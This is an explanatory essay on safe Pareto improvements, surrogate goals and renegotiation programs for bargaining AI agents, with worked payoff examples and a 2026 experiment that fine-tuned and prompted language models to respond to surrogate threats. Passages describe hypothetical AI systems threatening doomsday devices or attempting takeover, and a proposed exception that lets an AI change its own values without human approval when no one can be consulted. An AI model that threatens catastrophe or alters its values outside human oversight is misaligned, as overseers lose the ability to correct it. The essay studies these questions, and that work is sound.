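One problem with random games is that the opponents are not very adversarial. In *GUARD*, Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025) studied games in which one player commits to an action and the other responds. In a random game, the second player's best response is unrelated to the first player's payoffs. Each of the first player's n actions therefore leads to a random payoff between 0 and 1, and the best averages n/(n + 1). With nine actions, this is 0.9, so the first player can do very well while almost ignoring the opponent. Krever and colleagues also built more realistic games from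 the movements of elephants that poachers might target and from maps of New York's infrastructure, and these games behaved differently from random ones.

Alon and colleagues found that eliminating dominated actions solved games designed for laboratory experiments substantially less often than random games of the same size. Random games may therefore overstate how well methods that rely on dominated actions work. A game involving a threat could still have the structure these methods need, as the Demand Game does.

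The mean gains are also hard to apply to threats, because they give every remaining outcome the same weight. In symmetric chicken, this would put the chance of a crash at 1/4 instead of 1/36 in equilibrium, so the gain from preventing crashes would look nine times as large. On the other hand, drawing payoffs uniformly between 0 and 1 leaves out disasters many times worse than losing the dispute, which are the main reason to worry about threats.

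Ties for the highest total payoff also matter. They almost never occur among random payoffs, but a simple threat produces one. The players' total is zero both when Bob hands Alice 40 dollars of business and when she backs down. No outcome has a higher total, and each player's payoff differs between these two, so no token game with payments can be an SPI. If the business were worth only 30 dollars to Alice, an SPI would exist, but only for Bob. It would cut his loss by a quarter, from 40 dollars to 30 when his agent yields and from 200 to 150 when Alice carries out her threat.

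## How far renegotiation limits the loss

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé build the fallback into each agent's own strategy. The agent keeps the demand it would have made anyway and adds an outcome it will accept if the two sides' demands turn out to be incompatible. The researchers measure the benefit as a guaranteed floor, the least that each side can end up with. Unlike the expected loss from conflict, this amount does not depend on how likely conflict is. An SPI comparison also avoids probabilities, but it gives no amounts.

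### Agents that read each other's commitments

The setting is a program game, or open-source game, in which each player submits a computer program that takes the other player's source code as input and returns an action. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player can do better by changing only their own program.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, for example, Alice and Bob are in equilibrium if both submit a program that cooperates only with copies of itself. If Bob submitted anything else, Alice's program would defect, and he would get at most 2 instead of 3. The "program" could also be a set of instructions to a representative, as long as the other side can read them.

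Agents that can read each other's code can still make incompatible demands. In the Scheduling Game, Alice and Bob each choose a meeting slot. Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 1 if both choose the first slot, and these payoffs are swapped if both choose the second. If they choose different slots, both get 0. Programs can support either slot as an equilibrium, but the players still have to agree on one, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out about results of this kind.

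Suppose each player can submit an insistent program or a flexible one. A flexible program gives way to an insistent one and tosses a coin with another flexible one, for an average of 2 each. If Alice thinks Bob's program is flexible with probability r, insisting is worth 3r to her and being flexible is worth 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r, so she does better by insisting if r is above one half. If each player is 60% sure that the other is flexible, both insist and get nothing.

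Each owner has chosen the program that is best according to their own beliefs, though those beliefs may be wrong. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call this a subjective equilibrium.

Alice might avoid the collision by making her demand conditional, so that her program backs down whenever it finds an incompatible demand, but this could encourage the other side to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this problem in a case where two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done. Each system might reason that being known to back down would lead the other to demand more, so both have a reason to keep their demands unconditional.

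### The algorithm, line by line

A renegotiation program has two parts. One is a default program, which is whatever the player would have submitted anyway. The other is a renegotiation function, which takes a bad outcome and names a replacement that is at least as good for both sides. The program runs as follows:

1. Read the other side's program. If it is not a renegotiation program, run the default program against it and stop.
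2. If it is one, work out what would happen if the two default programs played each other.
3. Apply both renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If they name the same replacement, play your part in it.
5. If they don't, play your part in the original outcome.

In the dispute over 100 dollars, a war would cost each side 20 dollars, and each has an even chance of winning. If both default programs demand 70 dollars, the outcome predicted in step 2 is a war, worth an average of 30 dollars to each side. If both renegotiation functions replace the war with a lottery that gives one side the whole 100 dollars, with the same odds as the war, each side averages 50 dollars without lowering its demand. Together they save the 40 dollars that the war would have destroyed.

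A lottery requires both sides to know their odds of winning the war. If they don't, they could agree to simulate the war and honour the result, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls simulated conflict. The outcome that replaces the conflict doesn't have to be efficient. In the Center's example, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but if these are incompatible, both programs propose that each side attempt a takeover without any doomsday devices.

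In the first result of the 2024 paper, each player does at least as well with a renegotiation program as with its default program alone. If the other side doesn't renegotiate, or names a different replacement, the outcome doesn't change. If both sides name the same replacement, the outcome is at least as good for each player. This assumes that nobody treats a player worse for being willing to renegotiate.

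### When the two sides name different replacements

Step 4 requires an exact match, which could bring back the original problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a plain-language account of the paper, gives an example in which one side accepts only a lottery with the same odds as the war and the other accepts only an even lottery. Suppose Alice would win the war 70% of the time, and war is therefore worth $50 to her and $10 to Bob. A lottery with those odds is worth $70 to Alice and $30 to Bob, and an even lottery is worth $50 to each. Both lotteries are at least as good as war for each side, but if Alice insists on the first and Bob on the second, they fight.

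The paper's second algorithm therefore lets each player name a set of acceptable replacements instead of just one. If the sets overlap, a rule called the selection function picks a shared outcome such that no other shared outcome is better for both players. Otherwise, the default outcome stands.

In the Scheduling Game, Alice could accept (3, 1) and every other outcome that gives Bob no more than 1. If Bob accepts only outcomes that give Alice no more than 1, the best outcome they both accept is (1, 1). If Bob's set also includes (3, 1), they choose that instead. Alice has protected herself against a collision without giving up her chance of getting (3, 1).

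The two players also have little reason to disagree about the selection function. A player who dislikes the function can choose a smaller set, and any result the players could reach under one function they could also reach under another. They only have to use the same function, much as they have to write their programs in the same language.

A fixed set can still leave a player worse off. Suppose Alice and Bob would have renegotiated to (1.5, 0.8), but Alice adds (1, 1) to her set as a precaution. If Bob's set contains both, the selection function might pick (1, 1), which lowers her payoff by 0.5. The algorithm avoids this by letting each player's set depend on the other's program, so Alice can add (1, 1) only where it helps her.

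### The floor

The Pareto meet minimum (PMM) gives each player their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the Scheduling Game, each player's worst efficient outcome is meeting in the other's slot, which gives them a payoff of 1, so the PMM is (1, 1). Alice and Bob could reach it with a lottery that gives each slot a one-in-four chance and otherwise cancels the meeting.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Total | Joint loss |
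|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either slot | 3 or 1 | 1 or 3 | 4 | 0 |
| PMM | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The floor halves the joint loss from a collision, from 4 to 2. If the two agents collide a quarter of the time, the expected joint loss falls from 1 to 0.5, provided their demands stay the same.

To get the floor, each player adds some outcomes to their set. Alice adds those that give her at least her PMM payoff and give Bob the larger of his PMM payoff and what he would otherwise have got. She leaves out any that make her worse off than before. Starting from (0, 0), she adds everything from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and Bob adds everything from (1, 1) to (1, 3), so the two additions meet at (1, 1). If they would otherwise have renegotiated to (0.8, 2), the additions meet at (1, 2), so Alice gets her floor and Bob keeps his 2.

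The main theorem applies to any subjective equilibrium in which the programs actually leave a player with less than their PMM payoff, whatever that player expected. Under the paper's assumptions, if all players extend their sets in this way, the new programs are also a subjective equilibrium and give everyone at least their PMM payoff.

The argument starts with Alice's choice, holding Bob's program fixed. If Bob's set contains none of the outcomes she has added to hers, nothing changes. If it contains some, each of those is at least as good for both players as what they would have got without the additions. The theorem requires that such additions never lead the selection function to pick a worse outcome for either player. Alice therefore does at least as well against every program that she thinks Bob might use. The same is true of Bob, and once both have extended their sets, the additions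 always overlap at a point that meets both floors.

"At least as well" includes the case where Alice gains nothing from the additions because she is certain that Bob will never accept any of them. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore assume that indifferent players choose the larger set. This seems reasonable if the additions take no effort to write or check, but even a little effort could reverse the choice.

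Economists had already derived the same floor for players who know each other's strategies exactly. Yudkowsky's 2013 scheme for agents with different ideas of fairness also reaches it if everyone uses the scheme, but he did not prove that each agent would want to. The main contribution of the 2024 paper is proving that they would.

### Why not offer more?

A fallback of (2, 2) would eliminate the waste, but Alice could lose the outcome she most wants by offering it. Suppose Bob's program would have accepted (3, 1). If he expects Alice to accept (2, 2) as well, he can remove (3, 1) from his set. He then gets 2 instead of 1, and she gets 2 instead of 3.

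At (1, 1), by contrast, Bob gets no more than he would have got by giving in to Alice completely. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the offer doesn't create perverse incentives because Bob gains nothing by holding out if Alice's program makes no concessions. But he no longer loses anything by holding out either, whereas without the fallback he would get 0 instead of 1.

The argument can't guarantee more than the floor. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that Bob will accept anything, including (3, 1), and a 10% chance that he will accept only outcomes that give her 1 or less. If she accepts nothing that gives Bob more than 1, she expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If she also accepts (2, 2), and the selection function picks it whenever both accept it, she expects only 1.9, so she doesn't accept it. If Bob has the mirror-image beliefs, they end up at (1, 1), an outcome each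 thought had only a 10% chance.

More rounds of renegotiation do not solve this. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé consider players who renegotiate any fixed number of times and must make some progress in every round. If each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, each makes only tiny concessions until then. The final result can be arbitrarily close to the PMM.

### How much the floor is worth

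The floor in the Scheduling Game is fairly high because even the loser gets something from the meeting. But if two sides can divide a prize in any proportion, each side's worst efficient outcome is to get nothing, so the PMM is zero for both. The next table applies this to a prize of 100 dollars that each side has an even chance of winning in a fight.

| Cost of a fight to each side | Value of a fight to each side | Joint loss from a fight | Joint loss with the floor |
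|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 70 | −20 | 140 | 100 |
| 500 | −450 | 1,000 | 100 |

The floor matters only when a fight would be worse than total surrender. It then caps the joint loss at the value of the prize, however destructive the fight would have been. It therefore does more to prevent catastrophic losses than ordinary ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that, in the case of mutually assured destruction, two sides that would each rather give in to any demand than be annihilated would avoid annihilation.

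For Alice's advertising threat, the floor depends on what Bob can give away. If he can give away only the 40 dollars of business, his worst efficient outcome is to lose 40 dollars and Alice's is to gain nothing, so the PMM is −40 for Bob and 0 for Alice. They could reach it if Bob threw away 40 dollars whenever Alice would have run the advertisements. The table compares this with the surrogate goal of burning money, using the same probabilities as before.

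| Design | Bob | Alice | Expected joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default play | −40 | +22 | 18 |
| Perfect surrogate goal | −28 | +22 | 6 |
| Renegotiation to the PMM | −30.40 | +28 | 2.40 |

Renegotiation wastes the least, but Bob does slightly better with the surrogate goal. Alice gains 6 dollars from renegotiation because she never has to pay for the advertisements, and this gain gives her more reason to threaten people. A perfect surrogate goal leaves her profit unchanged.

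If Bob could also sign over his whole firm, worth 1,000 dollars, doing so would be efficient too. His floor would then be a loss of 1,000 dollars, far worse than the 200 dollars of harm from the advertisements, so the guarantee would be worth nothing to him. The floor therefore protects a target best when what a threatener can take is limited.

### Committing at the same time

The theorem assumes that the players choose their programs independently. Neither can influence the other by committing first, and neither treats their own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. Real agents might violate both conditions. For example, an AI system could announce an aggressive commitment early in the hope that others will adapt to it.

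The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that, in unpublished work, the core argument doesn't seem to require the agents to choose simultaneously, but it says this needs more careful checking. If the argument is weaker when one side moves first, an agent that waits too long to commit could lose the chance to renegotiate.

The players must also know each other's payoffs to work out the PMM. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé expect that they can extend the result to cases with private information by using programs that disclose this information conditionally.

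### Reading the other program

Renegotiation also depends on whether agents can understand each other's programs. In a 2013 tournament, described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), programs played the prisoner's dilemma after receiving each other's source code. Analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. In a later tournament, programs had a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

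A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself doesn't need to analyze the other program's behavior. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that this approach is brittle. Two programs that behave identically would fail to cooperate if one contained an extra space. Simulating the other program is more flexible, but the same paper cites work showing that simulation can make the players worse off by enabling new threats.

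The tournament is weak evidence about AI agents in 2026, which are much better at reading code than the programs people wrote for it. But to renegotiate, Alice has to predict what Bob's program will do and also know what it would have done if hers had been different. Otherwise she cannot tell whether he is demanding more because of her fallback. This may be easy for a short program, but nobody yet has a way to prove what an AI system would have done when its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers.

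### Will willingness to renegotiate be punished?

The assumptions about beliefs are the most disputed. Alice must be certain that a program that never renegotiates will not treat her worse for being willing to renegotiate. She must also be certain that if she adds outcomes to her set, Bob will not respond by removing outcomes from his.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's plain-language account called these assumptions mild, because Bob gains nothing by punishing Alice. By 2026, the Center was listing objections to them, including that agents may respond to crude signals instead of the details of a program. For example, Bob might avoid studying Alice's program closely for fear of being manipulated, and bargain harder with anyone who renegotiates.

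Suppose Alice and a Bob of this kind would otherwise have tossed a coin for the slot, averaging 2 each, but Bob now insists on his own slot and Alice gets 1. She loses 1 each time she meets an opponent like this and gains 1 each time the fallback prevents a collision. Renegotiation therefore benefits her only if she expects the fallback to prevent collisions more often than she meets such opponents.

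The other objection is a flaw in the second algorithm, which DiGiovanni credits to Lukas Finnveden in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. With the extended set, Alice's program offers the PMM to anyone who uses the same kind of program, however hard they bargain, so Bob has little to lose by becoming more aggressive.

Suppose Bob can accept (2, 2) or hold out for (1, 3), and he thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice's program will give way. Without the fallback, holding out is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to him, so he accepts the 2. With the fallback, he also gets 1 when her program does not give way, which raises the value of holding out to 2.2. He holds out, and Alice gets 1 instead of 2 whether or not her program gives way. Her offer has made her worse off, so she was wrong to be certain that nobody would punish it.

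Under the proposed repair, Alice's program would add the fallback only if Bob's program was not bargaining harder because of it. Bob would lose the fallback by holding out, so holding out would again be worth 1.8 to him and he would accept (2, 2). DiGiovanni thinks the repair looks straightforward but has not yet confirmed it formally.

Without the repair, two players who both use the extended sets still get at least their floors because of how the sets overlap, but it is unclear whether each would choose to use them. The repair also depends more heavily on readable programs, since Alice's program has to work out what Bob's would have accepted if she had offered no fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk is looking into whether a surrogate goal could avoid this requirement. If Alice handed all her bargaining to an agent with such a goal, Bob might only have to check what the agent wants, instead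 of how it would have behaved in hypothetical negotiations.

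## Whether protection from conflict raises demands

Bob's surrogate goal saves him 12 dollars per threat if Alice still demands 40 dollars and his agent still refuses three times in ten. Both the demand and the refusal rate could change once a refusal does less damage. People with insurance may take more risks, and similarly, agents with less to lose from a breakdown may demand more, refuse more often or make more threats.

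### How far demands can rise

By default, Bob expects to lose 40 dollars per threat. With the surrogate, he loses only the demand times the 70% chance that his agent yields. If Alice's new demand is R′, the surrogate stops helping him when

0.7 × R′ = 40, or R′ = 57.14.

If Alice raises her demand from 40 dollars to about 57, she therefore cancels Bob's whole benefit from the protection. Her expected gain rises from 22 dollars to 34. The joint loss stays at 6 dollars because the extra money only moves from Bob to Alice, so anyone who measured only the joint loss would miss the change.

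In general, the break-even demand is R + qeT/(1 − q), where q is the refusal rate, e is the chance that Alice follows through and T is the harm. The more harm the surrogate prevents, the further demands can rise before Bob loses the benefit. If the advertisements would do 2,000 dollars of harm and the probabilities stayed the same, the demand would have to reach 211 dollars.

More frequent threats can do the same damage as larger demands. If Alice keeps asking for 40 dollars but threatens Bob 43% more often, he is no better off than before he was protected. A 20% larger demand combined with 19% more threats has the same effect.

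The figure of 57 dollars assumes that Bob's agent still refuses 30% of the time when the demand is larger. If it refused 40% of the time, Bob would lose about 34 dollars and still be better off than by default. Alice would make about 26 dollars, so she would still gain from the increase. She would stop gaining from it if Bob's agent refused more than about 46% of the time.

### Who has a reason to bargain harder

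None of this explains why Alice would wait for the surrogate before asking for 57 dollars. If burning money costs her as much as advertising and Bob's agent responds in the same way, the larger demand is no more profitable than it was before. The surrogate gives her a new reason to raise her demand only if burning money costs her less, perhaps because the advertisements could have led to a lawsuit. In Fearon's model, too, Alice demands more if only her own cost of conflict falls, but halving both sides' costs leaves the chance of a fight unchanged.

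Bob has an obvious incentive to make his agent refuse more often, because a refusal can no longer hurt him. If the agent refused only the surrogate threat more often, Alice would go back to the advertisements. But he could make the agent tougher against both threats, and then she would have no reason to prefer the advertisements.

| Chance that the agent refuses either threat | Bob | Alice | Joint loss | Joint loss if Alice ignores the surrogate |
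|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −28 | +22 | 6 | 18 |
| 50% | −20 | +10 | 10 | 30 |
| 65% | −14 | +1 | 13 | 39 |

At 65%, Bob loses half as much as he did at 30%, and Alice makes almost nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues say that one advantage of surrogate goals over a policy of refusal is that they do not harm the other player. This is true in the top row, where the agent refuses as often as it would have by default, but not in the other rows. The last column shows that Bob's tougher agent also causes more real advertising than his old one did if Alice overlooks the surrogate.

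Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard. *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a paper on financial risk, explains that an insurer that cannot observe what its customers do cannot insure them fully and also preserve their incentive to be careful. Insurers usually respond by leaving customers with part of the loss. A surrogate goal instead separates the protected person from the agent that makes the decision. Bob is fully covered, but his agent minds burned money as much as Bob minds the advertisements, so it still has a full incentive to be careful. The arrangement fails if Bob can still influence how the agent bargains.

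### Conditions that keep demands in place

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda defines several conditions that would rule out such changes. The simplest is demand preservation, which requires a strategy modified by an SPI to make the same demands as the original strategy. A renegotiation program that keeps its original demand and only adds a fallback meets this condition.

For surrogate goals, the corresponding condition is concession equivalence. Suppose the threatener would lose k times as much by carrying out a threat against the original goal as by carrying out one against the surrogate. The target's policy is concession-equivalent at the ratio k if, for every demand, the target is equally likely to concede to either threat when both are equally credible. This condition concerns how an agent responds to threats, so the agent can meet it without changing its preferences more broadly.

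A ratio above 1 compensates Alice for any doubt about the surrogate, but it also improves her bargaining position. Under Baumann's formula, a ratio of 1.01 raises Bob's settlement from $10 to $10.10. A 5% doubt requires a ratio of about 1.45, which raises the settlement to $13.10. The Center calls a surrogate goal an "approximate" SPI for this reason.

Concession equivalence compares two threats under one policy but does not limit how tough that policy is. All three rows of the table above satisfy it with a ratio of 1. An agent that always refused both threats would also satisfy it.

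The two remaining conditions therefore concern how an agent chose its strategy. Participation independence requires the agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not take part. Both also require demand preservation. The Center describes the definitions as provisional and has not settled which condition a counterpart would insist on.

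Its example of the difference is an agent that demands 60% of a prize whether or not the other side participates, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other side would not participate. This agent satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

The dispute over 100 dollars shows how this could happen. A war is worth 30 dollars to each side, and a lottery that replaces it is worth 50. Suppose Bob would certainly accept an even split, and Alice correctly believes that there is a 60% chance he would accept 40 dollars. She must choose her demand before she knows whether he will agree to the lottery. If she expects a war after a refusal, demanding 60 dollars is worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48 dollars, so she asks for 50. If she expects the lottery, demanding 60 is worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 56 dollars, so she asks for 60. She makes the larger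 demand whenever she thinks there is more than a 25% chance that Bob will agree to the lottery.

| Situation | Alice's demand | Alice | Bob | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice knows that Bob will not participate | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Alice expects him to participate, and he does | 60 | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Alice expects him to participate, and he does not | 60 | 48 | 36 | 16 |

Once Alice has demanded 60 dollars, Bob does better by participating, because he gets 44 dollars instead of 36. But he would have had 50 dollars if she had never expected the lottery. The SPI is safe compared with her demand for 60 dollars, but she made that demand because she expected the SPI. Both of them do worse in the last row than in the first, which is why the Center sees some value in foreknowledge independence even if no counterpart requires it. An AI system that set its demands as if it could not rely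 on an SPI would at least not cause extra conflict with agents that never use one.

### What the proofs cover

Participation independence follows directly from the setup in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. The players choose their programs independently, so Alice's default program cannot depend on whether Bob's renegotiates.

The paper proves that players lose nothing by adding renegotiation if they are certain that nobody will punish it. But the proof starts from an equilibrium of a game in which renegotiation is already available. It does not compare the demands in that equilibrium with those the players would have made without renegotiation, so Alice's move from 50 dollars to 60 is consistent with the theorem.

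Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise prove their guarantee relative to the default instructions to the delegates. If the prospect of an SPI changes those instructions or the principals' choice of delegates, the guarantee is relative to the new default.

Concession equivalence rests on an informal argument that Alice would rather threaten the surrogate, and that neither side gains a significant reason to change its demands, if everything else stays fixed. Whether surrogate goals would be in each agent's own interest is even more speculative. In the discussion published with *Update for readers*, a note on the renegotiation result, one of the researchers expects that an argument like the one for renegotiation would work for surrogate goals under different assumptions, but does not give that argument.

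### Kovařík's objections

Vojta Kovařík's *Formalizing Objections against Surrogate Goals* (2021) is the fullest attack on the idea that everything else stays fixed. For the sake of argument, Kovařík accepts Oesterheld and Conitzer's two assumptions, that delegates ignore dominated actions and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. He argues that SPIs need a third assumption to work fully as intended: outside the situation that the SPI covers, principals and delegates must behave as if SPIs did not exist.

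He illustrates this with a "Surrogate Fairy". The principals have already sent out their delegates and can no longer influence them, and nobody has heard of an SPI. The fairy then offers a contract that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. Signing it is safe because nobody could have prepared for the offer. In real life, people would know about the contract beforehand. A principal might secretly instruct an AI system to be more aggressive, or might come to prefer aggressive systems without noticing. Even if no principal changes anything on purpose, aggressive systems could do better and become more common.

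Kovařík's main example is a merchant who sends caravans through a forest with bandits. When armed bandits demand a share of the goods, a caravan that gives in ends up with 3 and one that resists ends up with −2, so caravans give in. If the bandits instead come unarmed, on the understanding that caravans will respond as they would to armed bandits, a caravan that gives in gets 4 and one that resists gets 9.

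The merchant can technically keep to this understanding by telling his caravans to resist all bandits, armed or not. If a share s of the bandits still carries weapons, resisting is worth 9 − 11s on average and giving in is worth 4 − s. Resisting is better when more than half of the bandits come unarmed. The bandits, who used to get 3, would then do better to become farmers and get 1.

Kovařík points out that the other side could be rangers, instead of bandits, who collect a fee for keeping the forest clear of monsters. Few people would mind if the bandits gave up, but if the rangers left, the merchant would get −1 instead of 3, and both sides would be worse off than without the SPI.

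The outcome depends on the setting. If merchants and bandits meet at random and copy whatever has worked, bandits first start coming unarmed, then merchants start resisting, and finally the bandits leave. If the same parties keep meeting indefinitely, the merchants may keep giving in to unarmed bandits, because the bandits can threaten to bring their weapons back. If the bandits can visibly commit to a policy beforehand, they do best to reject the SPI and stay armed, since this forces the merchants to give in.

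### Replies to the objections

Caspar Oesterheld replied that he and the others who developed the idea already knew about the extra assumption, and that it is less unrealistic than Kovařík suggests. He agreed that it could fail, for example if he planned to give an AI system a surrogate goal in 20 years and that plan changed many of his decisions in the meantime. But an agent that immediately changes its own goals makes all its later decisions under the new goals. An SPI for a single isolated dispute also leaves little time for other behaviour to adjust.

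He gave the example of two people who send lawyers to settle a dispute and, by contract, pay them only according to the payoffs of the modified game. A client could beg his lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would lose money by obeying. Oesterheld conceded that the SPI might lead a client to hire a more aggressive lawyer, though many people would use their usual one. Kovařík suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise. He thought the scheme was most likely to work in one-off disputes, where there has been little selection for aggression.

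Another commenter argued that the merchant needed to make a stronger promise. The merchant should first work out how often his caravans would resist if all bandits were armed, and then commit to resisting at that rate. Bandits should come unarmed only in return for this promise. Kovařík accepted the point but said he had no idea how a person or an institution could make such a promise, because a world without the SPI might have developed quite differently. He thought such a promise was more realistic for very advanced AI systems.

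The weaker promise is much like concession equivalence, and the stronger one is close to foreknowledge independence. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites Kovařík's objection and Oesterheld's 20-year example when explaining foreknowledge independence. The disagreement is now mostly about when an agent can make the stronger promise credible.

Kovařík also raised several objections that do not depend on higher demands:

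- An agent that fears water guns as much as real ones might spend its resources campaigning for a ban on water guns. He thought a better design might avoid this, for example one that overrides the final action instead of changing what the agent wants.
- In repeated dealings, an agent might refuse a good SPI in the hope of being offered a better one next time. He considered this quite likely and saw no simple solution.
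- The parties still have to agree on which SPI to use, and then on an outcome within it. Oesterheld called these limitations and not objections, in the way that it is no objection to a smallpox vaccine that it doesn't cure cancer. He added that in some games every SPI that cannot be improved further makes a clash much less harmful, so even the less favoured choice is worth having.

Kovařík concluded that SPIs would probably turn out to be a new description of methods people already use informally, with similar benefits and limits. He gave this a 75% chance, which he called a wild guess, and described his results as mostly observations and examples. The caravan game proves that the prospect of an SPI can make one side bargain harder, but it doesn't show how often this would happen.

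### Why the order of commitments matters

Oesterheld's exception for agents that immediately change their goals depends on what they decide afterwards. Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of following through on her threat. If Bob knows that a surrogate is coming and sets the refusal policy himself, he refuses, because conceding would cost him 40 dollars and refusing will not harm him. If he adopts the surrogate first and leaves the policy to his agent, the agent compares 40 dollars with an expected harm that it values at 100 dollars and yields, as Bob would have done without a surrogate.

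The order of decisions also has to be clear to Alice. Kovařík describes a caravan that makes itself tougher before the bandits choose their weapons. If the bandits decide first and foresee this, they bring real weapons, which leaves the caravan no reason to become tougher. If each side believes that the other will adjust to it, the caravan resists armed bandits and people get shot.

Bob may fail to satisfy foreknowledge independence even if he adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. By then, he may have already chosen a developer known for building stubborn agents, or neglected other defences against Alice. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still trying to work out which decisions a principal would have to leave to a successor with a surrogate goal. If foreknowledge independence turns out to be necessary, the principal will have to leave more decisions to the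 successor, and the timing requirements will be stricter.

Other rules can also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center imagines developers who forbid a system to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a conflict left no humans to ask, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no one can be consulted. This would add a risk, because the system would have to judge for itself when the exception applied, but the Center expects this risk to be minimal.

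### What would show that demands had risen

Comparing demands before and after Bob adopts a surrogate would not show whether the surrogate raised them. Bob may have adopted it because he already intended to refuse more often, or because he expected larger demands. The surrogate may also attract a different kind of threatener. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to assign surrogates at random.

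Each of the Center's conditions could be tested separately. A test of concession equivalence would present the same agent with matched threats against its original and surrogate goals and compare how often it yields. A test of participation independence would vary whether the counterpart takes part in the SPI. A test of foreknowledge independence would vary what the agent believes about the counterpart's participation before it sets its demands. In the dispute over 100 dollars, only the last test would reveal the increase from 50 dollars to 60.

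Even that test would miss changes that principals make before the agent exists. To detect those, researchers would have to tell only some principals that their agents will have protection, then compare the agents the two groups choose and the instructions they write. A rise in refusals of ordinary threats would be a warning sign, since a surrogate goal is supposed to leave responses to those threats unchanged.

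A researcher would need about 356 threats in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the refusal rate from 30% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. A small study could easily miss that change, even though the increase would reduce Alice's expected gain from 22 dollars to 16.

The experiment by Miettinen and colleagues offers some indirect evidence, since defenders conceded less when both players faced a lower fee for escalation. But the lower fee applied to the players who made the decisions, whereas a surrogate goal protects a principal and leaves the agent with as much to lose as before.

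## Measuring losses in language-model agents

Oesterheld and colleagues published the simplest of these tests in April 2026. They had language-model agents read descriptions of matched threats against an ordinary target and a surrogate, and advise the person under threat whether to yield. They then compared how often the agents advised yielding in each case. The researchers knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals.

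### Matched threats

In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, who runs a restaurant, to pay for a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo says that if he refuses, it will spend some money spreading damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, it says it will burn the same amount of its own money if he refuses. Each of the 101 scenarios also has a pointless version, in which the threatener promises to spend the money on something irrelevant, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

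The researchers needed to include pointless threats because an agent that gave in to everything would treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike, and so would seem to have a perfect surrogate goal. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect this is because truly pointless threats rarely appear in training data. For example, if someone in a story threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread, the victim probably has some reason to mind.

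Other models seemed inclined never to give in. An agent that never gives in needs no surrogate goal, since it already responds to every threat the same way. The researchers therefore told the models to weigh costs and benefits for the user alone, to ignore silly or empty threats and to give in to highly effective ones. With these instructions, the models yielded often in some scenarios and rarely in others, which made a test possible. But the rates at which they yielded depend on the instructions, so they are poor evidence of how often AI agents would refuse threats in practice.

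### Four ways to give an agent a surrogate goal

The simplest method is to prompt the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 of its own money exactly as it would treat one spending $1,000 to harm the user, and to otherwise behave as before.

Another method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32. The training examples paired surrogate threats with answers that gave in as often as the original model gave in to the matching ordinary threats. For instance, if the original model gave in to an ordinary threat two times in ten, two in ten of the training answers to the surrogate threat would also give in. Answers written by GPT-3.5 itself worked better than answers written by GPT-4, the more capable model.

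The third method splits the task into three steps:

1. The model checks whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the text, replacing the threat with an ordinary one that would cost the threatener the same amount.
3. The model responds to the rewritten text, with no mention of surrogate goals.

In one example the researchers gave the model, an author threatens to burn $500,000 unless a publisher adds $300,000 to the promotion budget. In the rewritten text, the author instead threatens to leave the publisher, which would cost the author $500,000. The fourth method uses the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

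If the rewriting is accurate, the three-step procedure guarantees concession equivalence, because the same agent reads an equivalent text whichever threat it receives. The procedure also gives a suspicious threatener something to inspect. A fine-tuned agent is harder to check by reading its reasoning, because the sample answers in two of the three training variants never mentioned surrogate goals.

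### Measuring the mismatch

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so it has some probability of giving in to each threat. The researchers estimated this probability from 20 answers per threat. For each scenario, they compared the model's probability of giving in to the surrogate threat, with the new method in place, with its original probability of giving in to the ordinary threat. They then averaged the squared differences over all the scenarios, so a perfect surrogate goal would score zero.

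Squaring the observed differences directly would make every method look worse than it is. Suppose an agent has exactly a 50% chance of giving in to either threat. With 20 answers to each threat, the two observed rates will usually differ by chance. The squared difference would average 0.025, as if the true rates differed by about 16 percentage points. More samples would shrink this error but cost more money.

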